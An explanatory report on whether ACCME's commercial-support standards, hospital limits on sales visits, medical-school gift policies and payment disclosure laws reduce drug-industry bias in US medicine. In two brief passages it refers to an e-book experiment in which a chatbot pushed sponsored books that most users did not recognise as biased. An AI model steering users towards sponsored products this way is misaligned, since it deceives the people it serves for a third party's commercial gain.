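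The company still chooses where to send its grants. It can support this course and turn down an equally good one on diet and exercise. A school that hopes for another grant next year then has a reason to propose subjects that interest drug makers, even if no company tells it to. One idea ACCME put forward in 2007 would have stopped providers from learning companies' grant criteria, and the pooled fund would have taken the choice away from individual companies. The 2020 standards include neither measure.

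### Enforcement

ACCME normally reviews a provider every four years, or every six if the provider has earned a commendation. The provider writes a report on its own work, supplies records and attends an interview. A provider that breaks a rule usually has to file a progress report showing it has fixed the problem. More serious or repeated failures can lead to probation and then loss of accreditation.

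Enforcement was slow at first. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, the Senate committee's 2007 report found that 24 per cent of providers had not complied with rules meant to limit industry's influence, and that revoking a provider's accreditation could take up to nine years. Senators also complained that ACCME did not monitor what the courses taught (Wayne State University, *Senate committee reports on drug company grants for medical education*, 2007).

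ACCME responded by putting more providers on probation when they sought renewal. The share rose from about 1 per cent before 2008 to about 10 per cent in 2009. Kopelow projected that of every 100 providers reviewed between 2007 and 2009, 52 would comply with all the commercial rules at first, 89 after one progress report and 96 after a second.

In 2008 ACCME began a special audit of the roughly 100 providers that received most of the industry's money. All of them could describe suitable procedures, but the reviewers disagreed so much about those descriptions that ACCME could draw no conclusions. Kopelow blamed the audit's design, which asked providers for their procedures but did not produce the evidence reviewers needed to judge how well those procedures worked.

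Probation is now rare again. ACCME made 150 decisions in 2025, and about 1 per cent of them put a provider on probation or ended its accreditation (ACCME, 2026). Roughly another 22 per cent granted accreditation but required a progress report. Problems with speakers' industry ties were the most common reason for both outcomes. The fall in probation since 2009 could reflect better compliance or more lenient decisions, and the published figures do not show which.

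Complaints can trigger an inquiry between reviews. ACCME does not pursue anonymous complaints, but it withholds the complainant's name from the provider, according to its *Register a Complaint*. ACCME's *Policy Regarding Inquiries and Allegations of Noncompliance* (2024) gives the provider 21 days to supply the information ACCME requests. If the complaint concerns the accuracy of the teaching, the policy allows ACCME to have at least two independent clinicians review the complete course materials.

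When ACCME finds that a course included invalid content, marketing or a banned company employee, the provider must send a correction to everyone who took it. ACCME can also impose probation, withdraw accreditation or, if patients are in immediate danger, suspend the provider at once.

Inquiries have been few compared with the number of activities. Between the start of 2008 and July 2009, ACCME closed 12 inquiries involving the commercial rules and found violations in five. The providers it accredited directly ran about 101,000 activities in 2008 alone.

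Outsiders learn little from the process. ACCME publishes changes in a provider's accreditation status but keeps the findings of inquiries confidential, although it may describe a problem without naming the provider. It also publishes whether each provider accepts commercial support, but not how much. A doctor can learn from ACCME's published information that a society takes drug companies' money, but not whether that money makes up 2 per cent or 60 per cent of the society's course income.

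### How much industry pays now

Accredited providers reported that 22 per cent of their income for 2025 came from commercial support. A slightly larger share came from companies paying for advertising and exhibition stands.

| Source of income | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fees | $1,309 million (53%) | $2,077 million (54%) |
| Commercial support | $694 million (28%) | $842 million (22%) |
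| Advertising and exhibits | $390 million (16%) | $847 million (22%) |
| Donations and government grants | $71 million (3%) | $87 million (2%) |

Only 7.3 per cent of activities received commercial support in 2025, but they accounted for 22 per cent of doctors' participation, with each doctor counted once per activity. The average supported activity reached about 273 doctors, compared with 76 for unsupported activities. Publishing and education companies received 80 per cent of the support.

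Between 2015 and 2025, grants fell as a share of income, but advertising and exhibits grew enough to make up the difference. Grants, advertising and exhibits together provided 44 per cent of income in both years, although some of the advertisers may not sell drugs or devices. Doctors' societies and similar membership organisations earn the most from advertising and exhibits, which supplied 39 per cent of their reported CME income in 2025. The standards stop exhibitors from influencing a course directly, but a society that relies on their fees still has a reason to keep them happy.

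## Did the education rules reduce industry bias?

No study has shown that the education rules reduced industry bias. Some evidence from before ACCME's first detailed standards in 1992 suggested that company-funded courses changed what doctors prescribed. In later surveys, doctors rarely reported bias in accredited courses. But no published study appears to have measured the same kind of bias before and after a change in the rules, so the size of any effect is unknown.

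### Prescribing before the 1992 standards

In 1988 Bowman and Pearle published a study of three courses at Georgetown University, each sponsored by a drug company. Two courses covered calcium channel blockers and one covered beta blockers, which also treat high blood pressure. The researchers asked the doctors before each course and six months after it how much they had prescribed each drug in the past month. They considered the competing drugs similar in benefits, side effects and cost, so the doctors had little medical reason to favour any of them.

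Daniel Carlat, a psychiatrist who opposes company funding of CME, set out the results on his blog. For the two courses on calcium channel blockers, the sponsor's share of new prescriptions for this type of drug changed as follows:

| Sponsor's drug | Before the course | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procardia | 47.9% | 53.5% | +5.6 points |
| Cardizem | 31.4% | 50.1% | +18.7 points |

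In the third course, the sponsor's drug gained more than any other beta blocker.

The Procardia course provides a rough check on whether Cardizem was gaining popularity anyway. Cardizem's share also rose among the doctors who took that course, but by less than Procardia's 5.6 points. Cardizem therefore gained at least 13 points more when its own maker paid for the course (18.7 − 5.6 = 13.1).

The study does not prove that biased teaching caused the change. The doctors estimated their own prescribing, different doctors took each course, and they could have seen any amount of advertising in the following six months. Bowman and Pearle also suggested that sales representatives might have spoken to the doctors, or that the doctors might have felt goodwill towards a company that had helped pay for a good course. But a separate study of two of the courses' content found that the effects mentioned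 for the sponsor's drugs tended to be positive. One course also mentioned the sponsor's drug more often than its competitors. The university already had guidelines meant to prevent such favouritism.

In 1992 Orlowski and Wateska compared doctors' prescribing of two drugs before and after they attended all-expenses-paid company seminars at resorts. Prescribing of both drugs rose significantly within a few months, according to a 2017 systematic review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*. The study cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of the holiday. It is also weak evidence about courses under the current rules, which do not let company grants pay for learners' travel.

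Later summaries can make this early evidence look larger than it is. The German guideline *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital* reports that prescribing of a sponsor's products rises by 5.5 to 18.7 per cent after funded CME. These figures almost exactly match those in Bowman and Pearle's two courses, so they probably come from the same study. If so, the guideline reports percentage points as percentages, since Cardizem's share rose by about 60 per cent. The guideline also reports that hospital prescribing rose by 4.5 to 10 times after sponsored travel, but the same table prints an odds ratio as a percentage, so its figures need checking against the original studies.

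### What attendees report under the rules

Three later studies asked large numbers of attendees whether they had noticed commercial bias:

- Ellison, Hennekens and colleagues (2009), in *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, analysed evaluation forms from online courses on Medscape, a medical website.
- Kawczak and Carey studied 346 activities at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group. Policy & Medicine's *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference* describes their results.
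- Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues (2010), in *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education*, studied 213 live courses that a university ran between 2005 and 2007.

| Study | Response | Saw bias, with company funding | Saw bias, without company funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medscape | 1,064,642 forms (65.7%) | 0.84% | 0.48% |
| Cleveland Clinic | About 70% | 1.5% (one company) or 1.7% (several) | 2.0% |
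| University courses | 56% on average | Median of 3% across all courses | No link with the amount of funding |

For the last two studies, the table counts everyone who did not say that the activity was free of bias.

In the Medscape study, reports of bias were 75 per cent more common for funded courses than for unfunded ones (0.84 ÷ 0.48 = 1.75), although Policy & Medicine's *Extremely Low Rates of Bias Reported in Commercially Supported CME Activities* (2009) says that the study found no difference. The gap was only 36 reports per 10,000 forms, but with more than a million forms it is unlikely to be due to chance. The courses may also have differed in other ways, such as their subjects.

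The same article notes that 58.6 per cent of the activities with reports of bias had no company funding. Funded activities were still overrepresented, making up 28.3 per cent of all activities but 41.4 per cent of those with at least one report of bias. Part of the reason may be that they received more forms on average, which gave them more chances to be reported.

All three studies compared funded with unfunded courses after ACCME's rules were in place. Attendees reported little bias, but the studies have no figures from before the rules, so they can't show whether bias fell.

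### Why attendees are poor judges of bias

Doctors can report bias only if they notice it. Leaving aside false alarms, the share of forms that report bias is:

reported bias = share of attendees at biased courses × share of those attendees who notice

Medscape's figure of 0.84 per cent for funded courses could mean that 1 per cent of attendees took a biased course and 84 per cent of them noticed, or that 42 per cent took one and only 2 per cent of them noticed. Both would produce the same survey result. In the e-book experiment, too, most people reported no bias even when the chatbot had pushed a sponsored book.

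Omissions are especially hard to notice. Someone who takes a course to learn about a disease may not know that the speaker has left out a cheaper drug or a serious side effect. Steinman and colleagues warned that influence might have persisted in ways too subtle for participants to notice.

The American Academy of Family Physicians has compared attendees' ratings with those of monitors who were looking for bias. Davis, Galliher and colleagues report in *Evaluating Conflicts of Interest in Research Presented in CME Venues* (2008) that the two often did not correlate, so they relied on trained monitors and reviewers for their own study. Two monitors attended each of 19 research talks whose speakers had potential conflicts of interest, and only one of them knew the details of the conflict.

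In nine of the talks, the monitors disagreed about whether the speaker had mentioned a product available from only one company, which should be a simple question of fact. In six of those, the monitor who did not know about the conflict of interest said no, while the other said yes or was unsure. They also disagreed in nine talks about whether the speaker had given reasonable evidence. In seven of those, only the monitor who did not know about the conflict thought so.

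Knowing about a conflict may help people notice bias, or it may lead them to see bias that isn't there. Each talk had only one monitor of each kind, so some of the disagreement may also have come from ordinary differences between two people.

Doctors worry about company funding in general. For *Clinician attitudes about commercial support of continuing medical education*, Tabas, Boscardin and colleagues (2011) surveyed people at five live courses and received 770 replies. Of these, 88 per cent said commercial support introduces bias, but only 15 per cent wanted to eliminate the support and 42 per cent were willing to pay higher fees to reduce or replace it. Respondents also greatly underestimated how much companies contributed. Doctors could have these doubts and still report little bias in the courses they attend, either because only a few courses are biased or because they fail to recognise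 the bias.

Providers use attendees' ratings to defend their courses. In a reply that Carlat (2007) published, one provider answered a complaint about a psychiatry course by saying that 91 per cent of participants considered it objective, balanced and rigorous. It added that its reviewers had found no commercial bias and that the speakers stood by what they had taught. To establish whether the course was biased, an outside specialist would still have needed to compare it with the medical evidence.

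### What company-funded courses taught

Comparing courses can reveal patterns that someone who took only one would miss. Carlat (2005), in *How to Sniff Out Bias in CME Programs*, looked at psychiatry courses with different sponsors. Janssen, which made the antipsychotic Risperdal, funded one of them. In four of that course's five cases involving antipsychotics, Risperdal rescued the patient. In the fifth, the patient had fewer side effects after stopping two of Risperdal's competitors. Each case could have been medically reasonable, but together they made Risperdal look very good. However, Carlat knew who had funded the course, and a handful of cases cannot show how common this pattern was.

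In *Continuing Medical Education and the Marketing of Fentanyl for Breakthrough Pain* (2019), Infeld, Bell and colleagues tested what readers learned from a company-funded course on breakthrough pain, a sudden flare-up in someone who already has persistent pain. According to Mad in America, the course was accredited through Johns Hopkins University, and its funder sold fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for this kind of pain.

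The researchers randomly assigned 38 people, from doctors to research assistants, to read either the course or a clinical guideline on opioids that had no industry funding. They asked 23 of them to summarise the main points.

| | Company-funded course | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of "breakthrough pain" | 55 | 1 |
| Mentions of fentanyl tablets | 31 | 1 |
| Mentions of "death" | 0 | 26 |
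| Readers who named abuse or addiction as a main point | 3 | 8 |
| Readers who said the benefit of opioids was unclear | 0 | 9 |

Seven of the course's nine case studies concerned pain unrelated to cancer, for which regulators had not approved the drug. The course did not use brand names, so a rule against them would not have caught the problem. When the researchers asked another group of readers whether industry had funded their text, only about half guessed correctly.

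This was a small pilot study, and the comparison was uneven. A guideline has a different purpose from a course, and the number of times a word appears depends partly on the length of the text. The researchers had searched for a course on breakthrough pain without industry funding, but every course they found had funding from opioid makers. A doctor who wanted to study this subject would therefore have had no independently funded course to choose, even if each provider had kept its sponsor out of the planning.

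Internal documents show what the opioid maker Mallinckrodt hoped to gain from funding CME. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* (Bernisson and Sismondo, 2024) examined 876 contracts that became public through lawsuits against the company. Most dated from 2011 to 2014, when ACCME's 2004 standards applied. One grant gave an education company $2.5 million for courses on managing the risks of opioids. A manager's informal goals for the grant included "education on higher doses" and a better reputation with influential doctors. These documents are good evidence of a commercial motive, but they do not establish that Mallinckrodt controlled what the courses taught.

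### Newer evidence on prescribing

Researchers can now use prescription records instead of asking doctors to remember what they prescribed. For *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Lieb and Scheurich (2014) sent a questionnaire to 1,388 doctors, of whom only 160 completed it, and obtained a year of prescribing data from a German doctors' association.

The 2017 systematic review includes a study of sponsored CME among doctors in Germany. Doctors who said they never took part prescribed about 17 per cent fewer patented brand-name drugs per patient than those who did. Generic drugs made up 83 per cent of their prescriptions, compared with 76 per cent for the others. But doctors who avoid sponsored courses may already distrust drug companies and prefer generics, so the courses may not have caused the difference. The reviewers rated the study as having a high risk of bias.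 Another review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, classed the evidence on sponsored CME as moderate, but it appears to rely on the same study for its finding about prescribing. Because the doctors were in Germany, the results do not test ACCME's rules.

The largest study of prescribing after accredited courses was about opioids. Under a safety programme the FDA approved in 2012, makers of long-acting opioids jointly funded courses on safer prescribing. The FDA recommended the content, and providers developed the courses under ACCME's rules. Secrest, Phillips and colleagues (2023) compared the prescriptions of 24,428 doctors and other prescribers in the year before and the year after they took one of these courses (*Impact of the extended-release/long-acting opioid analgesics risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*).

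Some long-acting opioids are suitable only for patients whose bodies are used to opioids. Before the training, 65.9 per cent of the patients who received these drugs did not meet that condition, compared with 65.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of patients who also took benzodiazepines, which can dangerously slow breathing when combined with opioids, fell by 0.94 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the training had led to no clinically relevant change.

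This study found no sign that the courses worsened these kinds of risky prescribing, but also little benefit. It did not measure whether doctors prescribed more of a particular sponsor's drugs. It also had no comparison group of prescribers who had not taken the courses, and many other efforts to reduce opioid misuse were under way at the time. Critics who watched the programme's online courses in 2018 thought the courses might still encourage overprescribing, partly because the courses blamed addiction only on misuse of the drugs.

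These courses were also unusual because rival companies funded them jointly and the FDA supplied an outline. Joint funding gives companies less reason to promote any one brand, though they may all gain if doctors prescribe more opioids. The results are therefore weak evidence about a course with a single sponsor, such as the Cardizem course.

### The dispute over ACCME's reviews

ACCME commissioned and funded a review of the evidence by Ronald Cervero and Jiang He. The review appeared in 2008, while ACCME was considering whether to end company funding. Cervero and He found about 2,000 possibly relevant articles and kept ten. They concluded that there was "no empirical evidence to support or refute the hypothesis that CME activities are biased". Defenders of company funding then cited the review in letters to ACCME.

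Carlat (2008), in *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased*, accused Cervero and He of changing the test midway. One of the ten articles they reviewed, Wazana (2000), covered 29 studies of contact between doctors and drug companies and found that this contact appeared to affect prescribing. Cervero and He argued that none of the 29 studies had measured what happened to patients, so there was no evidence about whether the changes in prescribing were good or bad. Carlat objected that ACCME had asked them about bias, not harm to patients.

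Carlat pointed out that drug advertisements are biased even when their facts are accurate, and that nobody would accredit one as a course merely because it had not been shown to harm patients. He also argued that the missing study would be impossible to run. Researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to company-funded or independent courses and then compare their patients' health, and he thought no ethics board would approve that.

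*The Role of Industry Interactions with the ACG* (2012), an article about the American College of Gastroenterology, interprets the 2008 review as finding that CME changes prescribing, but that nobody knows whether the changes are in patients' interests. An honest course should increase sales of a sponsor's drug if the drug is better, so it makes sense to ask whether patients benefit.

But that argument does not work well for Bowman and Pearle's study. They considered the drugs roughly equal. Procardia gained the most in the course on calcium channel blockers that its maker paid for. In the one that Cardizem's maker paid for, Cardizem gained the most and Procardia lost ground. The two courses could not both have been moving doctors towards the better drug.

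Carlat's charge is therefore fair, but he overstated the evidence when he called it overwhelming. By his own account, only two of Wazana's 29 studies dealt exclusively with accredited CME. Cervero and He were also right that the courses Bowman and Pearle studied took place before many of the current rules. Bowman and Pearle's study is evidence that company funding could bias a course in the 1980s, but it cannot show whether that was still true in 2008.

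ACCME also commissioned and funded the 2014 update, Cervero and Gaines's *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*. The update again found no study that had specifically measured the effect of commercial support on bias in accredited CME, according to Policy & Medicine's *ACCME CME Literature Review Demonstrates the Effectiveness of CME*. Cervero said that if commercial support had a harmful influence, he would expect doctors to prescribe more of the sponsor's drugs, and that nothing had documented this. But Bowman and Pearle had reported that pattern in a study Cervero reviewed in 2008. He could have argued that the study was too old or too weak, but it did measure the outcome he described.

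ACCME does not appear to have replied to Carlat directly. Kopelow gave its general answer to critics in 2014, saying that reports kept citing one another's unsupported claims about bias and that "perception and beliefs are not evidence". That standard is reasonable, but Kopelow applied it inconsistently. He also said that the review "supports the success of the Standards for Commercial Support", although it had found no evidence either way. McMahon later wrote that data suggested the framework was protecting accredited CME from commercial bias.

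A lack of evidence of bias does not by itself show that courses are unbiased, because a researcher who had examined no courses would also have no evidence of bias. A researcher who examines 300 randomly chosen courses and finds none biased has good evidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, provided the method would have detected bias. Studies of attendees' perceptions do not meet that condition, however many attendees fill in forms.

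Some critics also overstated the evidence. Fletcher (2008) wrote in *Pharma and CME* that "evidence shows that commercial support distorts what doctors learn". The older studies give reason to suspect this, but they do not establish it for courses that follow the later rules.

Many of the people producing the evidence had a stake in the answer. ACCME paid for two reviews that bore on its own rules. Medscape funded the study of its courses and employed some of the authors. Kawczak and Carey had no outside funding, but they assessed courses at their own institution. On the other side, Carlat's newsletter business sells CME, which may compete with company-funded courses. Adriane Fugh-Berman, who worked on the breakthrough pain study, has been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over drug marketing. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are a good reason to want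 a test whose result depends less on who carries it out.

### What a proper test would need

A proper test would measure bias in the same way before and after a rule change. It would also need a comparison group, because courses can change for other reasons. For example, speakers may stop promoting a drug when its patent expires. Suppose specialists judged the following shares of courses to favour one company's drug without good medical reason:

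| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded courses | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Courses without company funding | 12% | 10% | −2 points |

The 2-point fall in courses without company funding suggests that funded courses would have seen the same fall without the rule. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore −10 − (−2) = −8 points. Data from funded courses alone would have given an estimate of −10 points, and a survey carried out only after the rule took effect could not have measured any fall.

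The specialists should not know who funded each course, since the monitors in Davis and colleagues' study often gave different answers when they knew about a conflict of interest. Researchers could give the specialists transcripts without the names of speakers and sponsors. At least two specialists should judge each course independently, using a checklist agreed in advance.

*Cologne Consensus Conference* (Simper, 2016) describes existing criteria from the German Medical Association's drug commission that could form part of such a checklist. Speakers must compare alternative treatments, take account of systematic reviews, and discuss the disadvantages of new treatments and the limits of the studies. A checklist with these criteria would cover what a course left out as well as what it said. Prescription records could then show whether doctors who took the course prescribed more of the sponsor's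 drug.

ACCME's rules on speakers' financial ties also apply to courses without company funding. If a new rule improved both funded and unfunded courses, comparing them would understate its effect. Similar courses in a country whose rules had not changed might be a better comparison. Researchers would also have to check whether companies had responded by funding different subjects or by moving money from grants to exhibition stands.

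The test would have to be large and expensive. Detecting the 8-point effect in this example would take about 700 courses in each of the four groups, by the usual rule of thumb. If two specialists each spent an hour on every course, they would need about 5,600 hours between them. Researchers could test a recent rule change by comparing online courses recorded before and after ACCME's 2020 standards took effect, if providers have kept the recordings.

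The existing studies fall well short of this:

| Study | Measured before and after a rule change? | Comparison | Judges unaware of the funder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and Pearle | No, only before and after a course | Courses with rival sponsors | No; doctors reported their own prescribing |
| Surveys of attendees | No | Courses without company funding | No |
| Davis and colleagues | No | Monitors who knew about the conflict | Some of them |
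| Infeld and colleagues | No | A guideline | Readers were not told |
| Lieb and Scheurich | No | Doctors who avoided sponsored courses | Not applicable; used prescribing data |
| Secrest and colleagues | No, only before and after training | None | Not applicable; used prescription records |

Providers still collect attendees' opinions. *Diversity, inclusion, and bias in Continuing Medical Education activities* (Bregger, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,284 evaluations from 210 activities held after the 2020 standards took full effect, but it focused mainly on diversity and inclusion. Bowman and Pearle's comparison of courses with rival sponsors would be a better model for studying commercial bias, especially if researchers used prescription records instead of doctors' estimates. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison under the 1992, 2004 or 2020 standards.

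## Limits on gifts and sales visits, and public disclosure of payments

The evidence is better for two other kinds of medical rule than for the rules on courses. Many teaching hospitals and medical schools limit what drug companies' sales staff may give doctors, and American law requires companies to report their payments to doctors for publication. Because these rules took effect on known dates, often only in some places, researchers could use prescription records to compare doctors under a rule with similar doctors elsewhere, before and after it began.

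### Hospitals that restricted sales visits

Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices to promote particular drugs, often with a meal or small gift. Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied 19 teaching hospitals, in five states, that had restricted these visits, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in May 2017. The American College of Physicians summarised the figures in *Restrictions on drug detailing may lead to less prescribing* (I.M. Matters, 2017).

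*Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017) describes a study that compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors in the same regions who were not under such restrictions. The data covered 16 million prescriptions for eight classes of drug between 2006 and 2012. For each doctor, the researchers calculated every drug's monthly share of prescriptions within its class.

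Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug accounted for 19.3 per cent of prescriptions in its class. Afterwards, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to its share among the comparison doctors (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 2.18). The average share of drugs that companies did not promote rose by 0.84 points from 14.2 per cent.

The effect varied by type of drug. Promoted drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) each lost more than 5 points. Those for depression, high blood pressure and cholesterol lost between 0.84 and 2.32 points, and the changes for diabetes drugs and antipsychotics were not statistically significant.

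The change in prescribing also varied by hospital, and was statistically significant at only nine of the 19. Eleven hospitals had limited gifts, restricted representatives' access and set out how they would enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those 11, but at only one of the other eight, whose policies lacked at least one of these elements. If the stricter policies made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. But the change at a hospital with few doctors may not be statistically significant even if its policy works, so these counts are a rough guide to which policies had larger effects.

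None of the hospitals banned sales visits completely. The most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts, which led Larkin to suggest that the gifts themselves influence doctors. That is plausible, because representatives could still visit and describe their drugs. But in an interview, *Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing Linked To Increase in Generic Drug Prescription*, Larkin left the question of which restriction mattered most to future research. The study did not examine whether patients' health changed.

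Enforcement may matter partly because staff do not always know the rules. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review, reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policies.

### Doctors trained under gift restrictions

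Gift restrictions during training may affect what doctors prescribe years later. King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, studied graduates of 14 American medical schools that had restricted gifts from drug companies by 2004. They compared doctors who graduated in 2003 or 2004, after their school's policy began, with doctors who graduated two years before it began.

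Younger doctors might prescribe differently for other reasons, so the researchers added a comparison group of doctors from 20 schools that did not restrict gifts until 2008. They matched these doctors by graduation year, specialty and how much they prescribed. They looked at prescriptions from July 2008 to March 2009 for three newly marketed psychiatric drugs, none of which was a breakthrough.

For two of the drugs, the new drug's share of prescriptions in its class was:

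| | Schools with early policies: older graduates | Younger graduates | Comparison schools: older graduates | Younger graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant | 7.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Paliperidone, an antipsychotic | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

At the schools with early policies, the stimulant's share was 1.5 points lower among the younger graduates. At the comparison schools it was 0.8 points higher, so the estimated effect of the policy is −1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3 points. The same calculation gives −1.4 points for the antipsychotic.

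King and colleagues reported their main results as odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means that the policy went with less prescribing of the new drug. After adjusting for differences such as specialty and how patients paid, they found:

| New drug | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.88 |
| Paliperidone | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.85 |
| Desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant | 1.54 | 0.79 to 3.03 |

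The stimulant result depends heavily on the adjustments, since the unadjusted shares give an odds ratio of about 0.71. Some adjustment was necessary because the groups differed. For example, among stimulant prescribers from the schools with early policies, 21 per cent of the younger doctors were psychiatrists, compared with 10 per cent of the older ones. The antipsychotic's odds ratio is about 0.25 with or without adjustment, but only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the drug, which helps explain the wide confidence interval.

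The antidepressant result could be due to chance. King and colleagues attribute it largely to unusually high prescribing by the older graduates of the comparison schools. If those doctors happened to like the drug, prescribing would appear to fall between the older and younger comparison graduates, which would hide a similar fall at the schools with early policies. The drug had also been on sale for only about five months when the records began, and accounted for 0.5 per cent of antidepressant prescriptions.

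Longer exposure to a policy was associated with a larger effect for the stimulant. Among graduates of schools with a policy by 2002, who had spent at least half their training under it, the odds ratio was 0.21. Clear monetary limits on gifts made less difference, with an odds ratio of 0.40.

Many of the 14 schools adopted their policies because of state laws or military rules, so the results are less likely to reflect scepticism of drug companies that the schools already had. But the study could not separate the effect of the restrictions from the effect of any teaching about marketing that came with them. It also could not show whether graduates would be equally slow to adopt a new drug that was clearly better.

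### Publishing payments to doctors

Disclosure laws let doctors accept payments but make those payments public. Massachusetts introduced one in 2009, several years before national reporting began, which let researchers compare its doctors with those in other states.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied four years of prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in five states. After the Massachusetts law took effect, doctors there prescribed significantly fewer brand-name drugs than the comparison doctors. The drop came mainly from doctors who had prescribed many of these drugs before the law, and it was greatest for drugs with large sales forces.

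Prescribing began to fall before the state released any data, so patients and hospital managers could not have been reacting to the published payments. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* puts the fall at about 4 per cent among doctors at teaching hospitals. But it describes a slightly different sample and says that high prescribers did not respond, which contradicts the published abstract, so the 4 per cent figure may not match the final results.

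In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) used records from a large health insurer to compare doctors in Massachusetts with doctors in neighbouring counties across the state border, who should face similar economic conditions and treat similar patients. They found that the Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for all three drug classes they studied: statins (which lower cholesterol), antidepressants and antipsychotics.

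Prescriptions fell for both brand-name and generic drugs, though by a larger proportion for brand-name drugs. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017), Manchanda said that doctors who were monitoring themselves might have begun to prescribe too little. Switching patients from brand-name drugs to generics would save money and still treat them, but a fall in both could mean that some patients went without a drug they needed.

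The two studies support each other, but they test the same law. Massachusetts also restricted some meals and gifts from companies, so disclosure may not have caused the whole effect.

### The national Open Payments database

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 extended disclosure to the whole country. Companies began recording their payments in August 2013, and the government published the first data on its Open Payments website in September 2014. Because the law took effect everywhere at once, there was no state without disclosure to use as a comparison.

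In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states, where the national law should have changed more. They examined meals and travel paid for by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019.

The number of doctors who received meals fell by about 888 a year in the average neighbouring state relative to Massachusetts, and by about 885 relative to Minnesota. The main analysis found no significant change in travel payments. These estimates are fairly rough, since each comparison used only 16 annual figures and the payments from before 2014 came from a different database. They also don't measure what doctors prescribed.

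Disclosure may do less to discourage large payments to the doctors companies value most. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017) found in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* that heavier prescribers still received high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure.

The database expanded in January 2021, when companies also had to start reporting payments to physician assistants and several kinds of advanced nurse, many of whom prescribe drugs. The newest study of prescribing, *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared these prescribers with doctors, whose payments were already public. It used 10.1 billion prescription claims from Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

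They estimated that the expansion raised the generic share of prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, or 23 more generics in every 10,000 prescriptions. With so many records, the estimate was statistically significant, but the researchers considered the effect too small to matter clinically.

Even the direction of the effect depends on how they adjusted for earlier trends:

| Generic share of prescriptions | Before 2021 | From 2021 | Change |
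|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and physician assistants | 85.00% | 87.27% | +2.27 points |
| Doctors | 82.68% | 85.26% | +2.58 points |

The simple comparison gives 2.27 − 2.58 = −0.31 points, which would mean that disclosure slightly reduced generic prescribing. But the two groups already had different trends before 2021. When Nadeem and colleagues assumed that each group's earlier trend would otherwise have continued in a straight line, the result changed to +0.23 points. The pandemic may also have affected the two groups differently.

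The expansion also had less room to change behaviour than the original law. Generics already made up 85 per cent of these prescribers' claims, and those who received industry payments got an average of about $500 a year, compared with about $2,700 for doctors. Nadeem and colleagues note that studies of the 2013 launch found that doctors prescribed brand-name drugs less often, but these studies covered only certain drugs and areas.

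### When advisers disclose a conflict

Publishing payments in a database differs from having an adviser tell a client about a conflict of interest before giving advice. Experiments in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that telling the client can make the advice worse.

Participants guessed the value of jars of coins with help from an adviser who had a better view. Participants earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was high. The researchers told only some participants about this conflict.

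Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. People who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. Similarly, people in the e-book experiment kept choosing sponsored books despite a warning and labels.

A made-up example shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can leave a client worse off. Suppose the client has to guess how much money is in a jar that contains $18. If the adviser hides the conflict, the adviser suggests $20, and the client subtracts $1 and guesses $19. If the adviser discloses it, the adviser suggests $24, and the client subtracts $4 and guesses $20. The client is more sceptical after the disclosure, but the guess is $2 too high instead of $1.

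Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser may exaggerate strategically, expecting the client to discount the advice. Disclosure may also give advisers a "moral license" to exaggerate, because the client has received fair warning. Cain and colleagues examined both explanations in follow-up studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

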